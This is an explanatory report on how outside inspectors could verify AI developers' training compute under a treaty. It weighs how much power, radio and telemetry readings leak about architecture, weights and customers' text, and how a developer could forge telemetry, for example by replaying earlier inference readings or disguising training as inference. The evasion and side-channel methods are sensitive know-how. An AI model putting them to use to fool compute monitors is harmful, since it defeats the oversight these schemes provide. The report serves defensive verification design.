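# Information leakage and tampering in the verification of AI computing

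## What a compute verifier measures and what each side fears

Compute verification means checking from outside what an artificial intelligence (AI) company has run on its computer chips. The developer (the "prover" in the technical literature) owns or operates the chips, and the verifier is an outside party that measures them and judges the developer's claims. Most interest in compute verification comes from proposals for laws or treaties that would cap the size of AI training runs, because few governments would accept a cap without a way to check that a rival keeps to it.

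Suppose two countries agree that no company may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train one model. A company in one of them declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵, and an inspector from the other has to decide whether to believe it. She could work out the total herself from the company's code, logs and finished model, but the company won't share these because she works for a rival that would want to copy them. So she asks for less information, such as readings from a meter on the electricity supply. She worries that these could mislead her, because the company runs everything behind the meter, knows the meter is there, and may have chips in another building. The company worries that a sufficiently detailed power trace may carry information about how the model is built.

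Declared work is the computation a developer says it ran, and covert work is any computation it ran but did not declare. Leakage is anything the verifier can learn beyond what the parties agreed to disclose. The verifier wants to find covert work, but the developer will allow an inspection only if the leakage stays small.

### Operations, training and thresholds

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such arithmetic, so the count serves as a measure of how much work went into a model. For a cluster of chips the total is

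C = n × t × p × u

where n is the number of chips, t the running time in seconds, p the peak speed of one chip and u the share of that peak that the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the company in the example used 30,000 of them at 40% of peak, its declared run took about 58 days.

An inspector who has counted the chips and knows the dates still can't confirm the claim. At full speed, those chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 58 days, 50% more than the limit. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, but the company would reach the limit at 67% of peak, or at about half that if it switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs roughly twice as fast. Whether the company stayed under the limit therefore depends on what the chips were doing while they were on,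 which is also what the company least wants to show.

Not every operation counts towards a training limit. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips run each batch of data forward through the model, then run a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, and exchange these corrections (gradients) with one another. Inference uses a finished model to produce output and needs only the forward pass. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. The same chips can do both jobs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using the difference in traffic between chips. They would put chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside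 that can carry tokens but is too slow for gradients. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model generates large amounts of output to learn from.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty begins. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then notify the European Commission. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, returned to 10²⁶. These thresholds trigger paperwork and safety duties but do not limit how much compute a developer may use, and developers report their own counts. The UN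 Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes self-reporting as a common feature of recent rules in the EU, the US and China, and adds that it does not replace outside oversight.

Researchers disagree about whether a total is the right thing to check. Scher and Thiergart use a threshold on pre-training (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) as a convenient proxy for risk, but allow that later agreements may have to cover inference and post-training. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks totals reveal too little about compliance with the rules states would care about, such as bans on particular uses, and wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something in between, with companies logging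 chip-hours by type of work and publishing the shares. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. They concede that their basic method would not survive the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. A single total reveals fairly little confidential information, while a record of every forward pass contains customers' data and business secrets.

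### Four sources of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspector's task into two parts. The inspector has to confirm that the declared work was what the developer claims, and that no other sizeable computation ran in known or hidden data centres. Some instruments are much better suited to one part than the other.

The evidence that is easiest to obtain comes from the chips. Telemetry is the data a chip reports about itself, such as utilisation, temperature and power, which operators already collect to run their data centres. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted a workshop on verification in May, explains in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that attestation on some current chips can prove that the code is unaltered and the expected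 model is loaded. The verifier must then trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and their handling of the keys. Attestation also gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the chips are in the developer's building. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach, but they also list severe problems, including untrusted suppliers.

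A verifier can also place its own instruments, mainly power meters, around the chips. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, these sensors estimate the total computation in a data centre, which should match the sum of the declared jobs. The readings are noisy and coarse, but FAR.AI considers the coarseness an advantage where leakage is the main worry. It also expects outside measurements to resist some kinds of manipulation better than the chip's own reports. However, these sensors deliberately read side channels, which are unintended physical or timing signals, such as power draw or radio emission, that carry information about a computation. A meter precise enough to distinguish training from inference may also pick up other information.

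Large models run across many chips, so the cables between them carry much of what an inspector would like to know. A network tap copies or fingerprints this traffic, but it records nothing about arithmetic that stays within one chip. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives only a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the record of the traffic without revealing its content. The developer keeps the record and must later produce whichever parts the verifier picks. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that engineers could in principle build the system from off-the-shelf parts and fit it to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues agree that some taps could go onto existing chips, but think the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

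Re-execution means running a declared computation again to check that it gives the recorded result. It is the most direct test of a declaration, but it needs the model and the data, so it has to take place in an auditing environment, an isolated facility where software examines confidential records and only an agreed verdict leaves. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computers this would require "a tall order". Exact repetition is also difficult because, as FAR.AI notes, adding the same numbers in a different order on an AI chip can give a different result. A larger limitation is that re-execution can't check runs the developer hasn't declared.

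For this reason, several proposals combine instruments in an approach researchers call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier checks part of it, and the developer then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The same percentage error becomes more dangerous as the developer's fleet grows. In the example, 30,000 chips working all year at 40% of peak perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so an unexplained share of just over a quarter leaves room for a run at the limit. With ten times as many chips, a share below 3% would be enough.

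### What each side demands, and of whom

A verification scheme has to pass honest work, catch covert work, and protect secrets. These requirements conflict more than one might expect.

A verifier should pass honest work, but Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at that volume even one false alarm per million checks means at least one every day. A mismatch might come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Treating every fault as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but a developer that can always plead a malfunction has less reason to fear detection. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a procedure of step-by-step disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Nobody has yet shown that such a procedure would satisfy two rival governments.

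The demand to catch covert work needs a numerical threshold. Cankaya asks that any evasion be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, but leaves open what scale would matter. On secrecy, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts like a data centre's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this "transparency-security tradeoff" as the central political obstacle for some of the agreements it studies.

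The difficulty of verification depends on who the parties are. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the developer is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal model weights, code and training data. Scher and Thiergart likewise plan for cheating by well-resourced states. Harack and colleagues add two pessimistic assumptions that make inspection harder: companies will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and armies and intelligence services will run secret work on hardware covered by the agreement. Parties like these cannot take for granted that a chip works as advertised. Cankaya treats a processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically, and so tries to keep the trusted computing base (the hardware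 and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold) as small as possible.

Cankaya argues that verification can work without perfect security, even against opponents this capable, and borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary is a party willing to cheat only if it expects to escape detection. An openly hostile attacker loses nothing by a failed attempt and can keep trying every available method, so a defender has to block them all. A covert adversary fails if it is caught even once, so the defender can combine several imperfect checks, some of them random, until cheating is no longer worth the risk. The same logic applies to a verifier that spies. Its equipment would have to send stolen data out through a link that the developer also reads, or through a physical signal that crosses the site boundary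 unnoticed, or else the verifier would have to corrupt inspectors and guards.

The covert adversary is a weaker opponent than the openly hostile one, and a scheme built for it gives a weaker guarantee. The scheme may let some cheating through, and it does nothing about a country that is ready to leave the agreement and train in the open. Cankaya also admits that an attacker could rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment and then use only what works, though it would still have to beat every layer at once, each time. The assumption that fear of exposure deters cheating is probably weakest when the potential gain is large. A government that expected a decisive military lead from one covert run might accept quite a high chance of exposure.

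### How an estimator goes wrong

An estimator is the rule that turns readings into a conclusion, such as how many operations ran or whether training took place. A simple example is the formula for C with a guessed value for u. Estimators fail in four ways.

The developer has the chips and often controls the software that gathers their telemetry, so it may be able to replace a true reading with a false one that suits it. Cankaya points out that the verifier would notice missing reports if the developer silenced a monitor. To avoid detection, the developer has to keep the monitor producing plausible reports.

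An instrument can also be accurate but miss work that bypasses it. The developer might use chips that appear in no inventory, or a cable with no tap on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Scher and Thiergart expect that cheats under a ban would favour highly distributed training, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

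An accurate reading may fit several explanations. A cluster that draws close to its maximum power could be training a model or serving one to millions of customers. This ambiguity is also a problem for an honest developer, because a busy month can look like a violation. Finer measurements would often distinguish the two, but they would also leak more information.

Finally, the developer can disguise covert work as something permitted, for instance by making training resemble inference in its power draw, probably with some loss of efficiency. Tests on ordinary workloads will not uncover this deliberate ambiguity, because nobody in those tests is trying to fool the estimator. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work from power draw and similar non-invasive measures is likely to be difficult when the adversary is a state. They hope that a developer might grant temporary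 access to its code, which would give the verifier correctly labelled examples to learn from. Re-execution has a similar problem, and Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the task of detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run.

These failures need different remedies. Tamper-evident seals make forgery harder but don't reveal a second, undeclared building. A full inventory of chips would reveal the building but wouldn't help interpret an ambiguous reading. An accuracy figure for a verification method therefore means little unless we know which of these failures the test allowed for.

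### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI companies had indicated for some time that they would rather slow down together than alone. FAR.AI cites OpenAI's view that a coordinated slowdown could be beneficial at "critical junctures", and similar public remarks by leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination within the industry and between countries. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. Dean and Larsen published their accounting scheme in November. Public opinion in the United States was also favourable, with 64% of adults saying in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

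The US and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a summit later that month produced a plan for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was expected to cover an exchange of practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

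After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. He did not describe any limits on training, and little is on record so far about verification. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". At home, his administration has preferred a voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor, who would examine model safety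 rather than count operations, by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

If governments agreed on a limit soon, they would lack the tools to check it while data centres kept running. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would allow them to be switched back on. Specialists mostly agree that the tools are not ready but disagree on how long they would take to develop. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for verification hardware that would work between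 states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

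## How much measurements reveal about a training run

A developer that lets an inspector measure its chips has to decide how detailed the readings can be. A monthly electricity bill reveals very little, but a recording of the current into one chip, with millions of readings a second, can reveal a good deal more. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much. Most were studying theft rather than verification, so their experiments show what a determined spy can extract, which is the right standard for an agreement between rivals.

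### What the developer wants to hide

| Secret | What it covers | Readings that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished product: anyone with a copy has the model | Radio emission or current recorded very close to the processor; unencrypted traffic between chips |
| Architecture | Number, type and size of the layers | Power draw or radio emission fine enough to separate one layer from the next |
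| Training settings | Batch size, learning rate, division of the work among chips | Rhythm of the power draw; volume and pattern of traffic between chips |
| Training data | The text, its sources and its amount | Traffic from storage; records of which parts of the model handled each token |
| Customers' text | Prompts and answers | Network traffic; the same records of which parts of the model handled each token |
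| Scale and timing of runs | Number of chips, start and end dates, failures and restarts | Almost any reading, including total electricity use |

Measurements expose some of these secrets far more than others. The learning rate, which sets how large a correction the weights receive at each step, is probably among the safest. It changes a number that the chips multiply by but not the amount of arithmetic they do, so it leaves little trace in power measurements. The timing of runs is almost impossible to hide from any working instrument.

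Whether a fact counts as leakage depends on the agreement. The company in the earlier example has agreed to disclose its total of 6 × 10²⁵ operations but not how often the run crashed, so it is leakage if the inspector's meter also shows the run's eleven crashes.

The inspector can also combine agreed facts with leaked ones. Suppose memory readings let her estimate that the model has 500 billion weights. Assuming six operations per weight for each token, she can use the agreed total number of operations to calculate that the company trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which it never agreed to tell her. The estimate would be rough, especially for a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, but a competitor would still want it. To protect the developer, an agreement therefore needs to specify what the verifier may conclude from the permitted instruments, as well as which instruments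 are permitted.

### Architecture

Of all these secrets, researchers have recovered architecture most completely from physical signals. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second while the card ran a neural network. Different operations draw different amounts of current, and the current drops sharply between operations. On an Nvidia Titan V, their software identified the operation in progress with 96.8% accuracy and recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The team also rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks from their signals and trained the copies from scratch. The copies performed almost as well as the originals.

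The signal depended on the type of operation, not the numbers being processed, so it did not reveal the weights or data. The sensor also had to be inside the computer's case, which would be difficult for a spy but not for an inspector with permission to install a meter.

More recent methods do not require touching the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna that fits in a backpack to pick up radio emissions from five models of consumer graphics card. They tested 260 networks that were new to their software. At the default distance of one metre, the software classified layers with 97.6% accuracy and got 94.0% of the layer settings, such as width, right. (Papers on this subject call these settings "hyperparameters", a word that elsewhere often means training settings such as the learning rate.)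 In a separate test on one of the cards, accuracy was about 87% for layers and 82% for settings at five metres, then fell steeply, to 42% for layers at seven metres. A concrete wall lowered accuracy on the settings only from 88.4% to 85.7%.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a data centre. Both teams recorded a single card running inference, while a large training run uses thousands of chips whose emissions overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas could separate the signals of neighbouring chips, but leave this to future work. They also found that other inference jobs on the same card mask the signal, and that a busy Wi-Fi router a metre away cut accuracy by about eight percentage points.

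But a verifier would have advantages over a spy in the corridor. It would know the exact chip model, which matters because the software's accuracy on layers averaged only 70.5% when it had been trained on cards of a different generation. The verifier's meter would be on the supply line and could record for months, whereas this study's recordings averaged 0.12 seconds. The forward pass of training should show the same layer pattern, although neither team tested this.

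### Weights

Weights are much harder to recover, because the signal has to depend on their values. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The network ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia single-board computer whose silicon is exposed. The researchers chose the network's inputs and held a probe directly over the chip. They needed on the order of 100,000 recordings, whereas an earlier method had needed millions.

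Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights from 100 centimetres away, through a pane of glass. The graphics card was an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They targeted only single weights, and assumed that the spy already knew the seven weights next to each one. After two million recordings, software ranked the 5,106 plausible values of each weight. For the three weights whose results they present, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They say that exploiting this leakage is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would stop attacks from a distance.

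The imagined model has 500 billion weights, more than a billion times as many as the 288. Training is also harder to spy on because the attack combines a great many recordings made while the weights stay the same, and a training run changes them at every step. A spy would probably do better to wait until the developer runs the finished model on the same chips.

Leakage is a greater concern when a developer adapts a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as many smaller developers do. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so anyone who has the public model needs only the additional weights to reconstruct the adapted one. But a run large enough to concern a treaty would more likely train a model from scratch.

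The long-distance recordings exposed some simpler facts without any of this effort. The number of tokens the model generated was plainly visible, because each token takes a separate pass through the model. Larger batches also made each pass longer. A developer that wants to hide how many customers it serves may care more about protecting these facts than a handful of weights.

### Customers' text

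Many current language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them to save computation. The router's choice depends on the text, so anyone who sees which experts were used learns something about what the customer wrote.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which picks 6 of the 64 experts in each layer. The attack used a program on the same machine as the model to monitor shared memory and the performance counters that the chip provides for software engineers. When the prompts were short health records in a fixed template, the program inferred the patient's details with 99.8% success. It also reconstructed the model's answers, getting 92.8% of the tokens right with the model running on an ordinary processor and 82.5% on an Nvidia RTX A6000.

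The health-record figure depends heavily on the template. When Ding and colleagues used free text of about 50 tokens, they identified the correct illness out of 116 only 56.5% of the time, even with a perfect record of the experts' workload instead of the spy's version of it. Models with many specialised experts leak more; accuracy fell to 9.5% with a model that has only four experts per layer.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested how much text can be recovered from a perfect record of a model's expert choices. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that picks 4 of 32 experts for each token at each of 24 layers. A decoder that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1% of the tokens. One that processed a whole 32-token passage recovered 91.2%, because the surrounding words help identify ambiguous tokens. When the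 researchers replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones, accuracy fell, but they could still recover much of the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp started from a record of the experts' choices, and Ding and colleagues used software on the machine, so neither team read the choices from a power meter or an antenna. A verifier's meter might still reveal something about them, because operators of large models often place different experts on different chips. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that a spy might then only need to see which chip is active at each moment. But a commercial service processes many customers' tokens together, which should make it harder to tell which token went to which expert. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem when the model was processing a prompt. All of the prompt's tokens went through at once, and the spy could see how many each expert handled but not which ones.

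The same risk extends to training data. Nuriyev and Kulp ran whole passages through the model at once, much as the forward pass of training does. A full record of the routing during training would therefore probably expose the training text, although they didn't test a training run.

### A ceiling on leakage

These results depend on how good the decoders are, and decoders improve. A developer that wants a guarantee against any decoder can get one by limiting what the verifier receives.

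If a report can take k possible values and the verifier receives m reports, there are kᵐ possible sequences of reports. Picking out one of them conveys at most

log₂(kᵐ) = m × log₂(k) bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a sealed instrument issues one verdict a day: "training", "inference" or "other". Then k is 3 and m is 365, and a year of verdicts reveals at most 365 × 1.585, or about 580 bits. The 500 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 8 × 10¹² bits. At 580 bits a year, the file would take about 14 billion years to leave the building.

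The ceiling holds no matter how the instrument produces its verdicts, even if someone has corrupted it to leak data through deliberate errors. But it limits only how much information leaks, not how valuable that information is. An encryption key is often 256 bits long, and the daily verdicts could leak one in 162 days. A verifier that already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt them.

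The count also has to include everything the verifier can observe. If the verdict may arrive in any minute of the day, the minute it arrives is part of the report, so the number of possible values rises from 3 to 4,320 and the ceiling rises to about 4,400 bits a year. A missing report counts as a value too. A careful design would therefore send reports of fixed length at fixed times, even when the instrument has failed.

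The maximum amount of information that reports can reveal rises very quickly as they become more detailed. The figures below are for one chip over one year, and assume 100 possible values for each telemetry counter and 256 for each reading of the electrical current.

| What the verifier receives | Ceiling, bits a year |
|---|---|
| One of three verdicts, once a day at a fixed time | 580 |
| The same, at any minute of the day | 4,400 |
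| One of three verdicts every five seconds | 10 million |
| Nine telemetry counters every second | 1.9 billion |
| Current, 38,000 readings a second | 9.6 × 10¹² |
| Current, 10 million readings a second | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

A low ceiling guarantees that little has leaked, but a high one doesn't show that anything has, because most of what a current meter records is noise or repetition. In the last two rows, the ceiling is above the size of the weight file, which means only that counting bits can't rule out theft of the weights. The ceiling also overstates the information in Nuriyev and Kulp's experiment. Choosing 4 of 32 experts allows 35,960 combinations, so 24 layers can carry up to 363 bits about each token, but the researchers put the true figure at no more than 206. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so even a heavily degraded record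 could be enough to identify the text.

### Whether coarser readings protect the developer

One compromise is to give the verifier a meter that takes readings less often. This helps only if the loss of detail hides the developer's secrets more than it hides the signs of training.

The first half of that condition has some support. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI jobs, at nearly 10 million readings a second. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 96.6% accuracy, while labeling everything "training" would have scored 54.8%. When they thinned the recordings 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell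 only to 94.6%. The lowest score, 92.1%, came at 76,000 readings a second rather than at the slowest rate, so differences of a couple of points probably mean little.

The loss was small because thinning removed more than 99% of the readings but very little of the signal. A recording can capture variations up to half its sampling rate, so the thinned recordings still contain everything below about 19 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp found that typically less than 1.5% of the signal's strength was above 20 kHz, in every phase of training and in inference. Thinning therefore doesn't hide anything a spy could have learned from the signal below about 19 kHz.

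Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure what a spy could extract from the thinned recordings, but two experiments on recovering a network's architecture give some reason for concern. Maia and colleagues measured essentially the same thing, the magnetic field of the current that supplies the card, and needed only 47,000 readings a second, though they thought a slower rate would miss the shortest operations. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed networks from 10,000 readings a second, but they had first captured the signal at 8 million a second and filtered out noise, which a slow meter could not do. The comparison is loose because the three experiments used different chips and networks, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't count on a 38,000-a-second meter to hide its architecture.

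A much slower meter might still distinguish the phases of training. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz, and a meter needs only about 400 readings a second to capture that range. At that rate, the shortest operations would blur together, but operations lasting tens of milliseconds, which Xiao and colleagues count among the short ones in their recordings, could still be separated. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test a rate that low, and they tested reduced rates only on undisguised work. A developer that hid brief bursts of training among ordinary inference might force the verifier to return to more frequent readings.

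Their results offer another way to separate detection from spying. The software was tested on models it had not been trained on, so it must rely largely on features that training runs share rather than on the details of one architecture. It also reduces each recording to at most 30 numbers. The verifier therefore doesn't need the recording if an instrument can analyze it on the spot, delete it and release only the verdict. The upper limit on leakage from one chip would fall from 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits a year to 10 million, or to 580 if the instrument reported once a day. But both sides would have to trust the instrument, since it would hold the recording for at least a few seconds.

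Researchers could start measuring the remaining leakage fairly easily, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, labelled with the model that produced each one. The test would be to remove samples from the recordings in stages and check at each stage how often software can still identify the model. If the software failed at some sampling rate, that would not prove the rate safe, because a better decoder might succeed. Recognising one of 17 known models is also easier than reconstructing an unknown one. But if software could identify the model at every rate at which detection works, slower meters would look much less attractive as a compromise.

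### Is once-a-second telemetry "privacy-preserving"?

Of the measurements with good evidence that they can detect training, the chips' own telemetry is the coarsest. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in and out of the chip's link to the host computer. Across nine types of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They call the method "privacy-preserving", and Gargiulo and Kulp describe telemetry the same way.

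Whether the label is accurate depends on what someone could infer from the counters' readings. The argument for it is that the counters never touch weights, data or code, but this doesn't rule out inferring information about them. In Maia and colleagues' experiment, the magnetic sensor had no direct access to the network's design, yet the researchers recovered the design from its readings.

The measurements probably don't reveal the most valuable secrets. An H100 at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations in the second between readings, so a single weight or a customer's sentence seems unlikely to leave a recognisable mark on the total. The order of the layers should also be safe, because a model usually runs through all of them in well under a second. These arguments rest on physics rather than on a limit to how much data the readings can carry. In a year, nine counters on each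 of 30,000 chips could in principle carry about seven times as much data as the weight file holds.

Other secrets are less well protected. The amount of memory in use roughly indicates the model's size, which the inspector needed to work out the amount of training data. The readings also show when a run starts, stops or crashes, and how many chips take part. If each training step lasts longer than a couple of seconds, as it may in a very large run, the timing of the steps should be visible too. Rahman and Tajdari report that their software learned to recognise the traffic pattern of one way of splitting a model across several chips. The way a model is split is a training setting, and a company that has found an efficient method would not want a rival to see it.

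The label also depends on the list of counters staying short, and a verifier has reason to lengthen it. Rahman and Tajdari note that a monitor with more information would detect at least as much as theirs, and they mention counters for the chip's matrix-arithmetic units and for traffic between chips as possible additions. They also cite an earlier system, WAVE, that read 24 finer counters and distinguished families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy. Ding and colleagues' spy also used performance counters, which on the graphics card tracked the workload of individual experts with a correlation of 0.993. A verifier that obtained such counters to find hidden training could also have inferred a patient's illness from some of them.

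## Can readings from the developer's own chips be trusted?

Rahman and Tajdari tested their training detector on genuine telemetry. In an inspection, the readings would reach the verifier through computers that the developer owns and administers.

### From the sensor to the verifier

| Link | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turns current or heat into an electrical signal | The manufacturer designs it, but the developer can physically reach it |
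| Firmware (software built into the chip) | Converts the signal into a number | The manufacturer, which signs each version |
| Driver | Carries data between the chip and the server's main processor | The manufacturer writes it, but the developer installs it and can change it |
| Operating system | Runs the driver and every other program | The developer |
| Collection program | Gathers the readings and sends them off | The developer, even if the verifier wrote it, because it runs on the developer's operating system |
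| Network | Delivers the readings | The developer |

Nvidia's recent AI chips run only firmware signed by Nvidia, according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The developer controls the driver and the software that runs above it. Servers also contain a small management processor with its own network connection, which can report temperature and power without involving the operating system, but the developer administers that too.

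The developer's engineers can therefore replace the driver or the collection program with one that reports any numbers they choose. Ordinary telemetry isn't signed, so they don't have to defeat any security feature to do this.

### Why a better classifier can't catch a forgery

The verifier would notice if a developer faked its telemetry by sending the same number every second, because real readings fluctuate and a chip's temperature lags behind its power draw. Replayed readings avoid this problem because they have both features. Suppose the company in the earlier example records its telemetry during a week of ordinary inference in March. In June it trains a model on the same chips and sends the March readings with new dates. The verifier's classifier (the software that sorts readings into training and other work) labels them as inference because they were recorded during inference.

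Improving the classifier doesn't help. Let X be honest inference readings and X′ forged ones. If the forgeries follow the same statistical pattern as the honest readings, then for any rule f

P(f(X′) = alarm) = P(f(X) = alarm)

The classifier flags forged weeks at the same rate as honest ones. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of honest weeks, it catches 1% of forged weeks. Adjusting it to catch half the forgeries would mean flagging half of the honest weeks too.

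Real forgeries may be imperfect. For example, the verifier could search for passages that repeat exactly, and the developer would then need more recordings or some way to vary them. But a developer with a copy of the classifier can test each forgery before sending it.

To do better, the verifier needs information that the developer can't choose or predict. A power meter outside the server might contradict forged readings. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) mentions surprise challenges, such as asking a chip for a quick calculation on model weights that should be in its memory. A chip that doesn't hold the weights would answer too late. Chips could also sign their readings, so that the verifier can reject any that came from somewhere else.

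### How a chip can sign its readings

Chip makers already sell most of the necessary technology under the name confidential computing. It works in five steps.

1. Secure boot: when the chip powers on, it runs a program from permanent memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and each program does the same for its successor. On Nvidia's chips, the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.
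2. Measurement: as each program loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. It combines the hash h with the contents of a register R by the rule R_new = H(R_old, h), where H is the hash function. Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that loads later can't erase the record of what loaded before it.
3. Device key: the manufacturer fuses a different secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. The chip uses this key to certify the keys that sign its reports, and the verifier can follow the certificates back to the manufacturer.
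4. Fresh random number: the verifier sends a random number (a "nonce"), and the chip includes it in the signed report. A report recorded in March contains the wrong number for June, so replaying it fails.
5. Isolation: an administrator could still alter a program after it has loaded. To prevent this, the hardware separates the program from everything else on the machine and encrypts its memory. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave.

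The latest server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. An older Intel product, SGX, protects a single program. Nvidia's AI chips can join a protected virtual machine through an encrypted channel.

To protect telemetry, the two sides would first agree on a monitoring program. It would run alongside the driver inside the protected virtual machine, read the counters through the encrypted channel and sign each batch of readings together with the verifier's latest random number. The developer's own software would then carry only sealed messages, which it could delay or delete but not alter.

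Nvidia's existing products don't quite fit this plan. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that full confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The mode leaves only coarse readings of the chip's health on the management path. Nvidia designed it to keep a customer's work secret from the machine's owner, whereas a verifier would want a mode that hides the counters from everyone except the monitoring program.

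Another difficulty is that each protected virtual machine can include at most eight AI chips, so the company with 30,000 H100s would need 3,750 virtual machines, each producing a separate report. The traffic among the eight chips is also unencrypted in the H100 generation, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt it.

### What a valid signature proves

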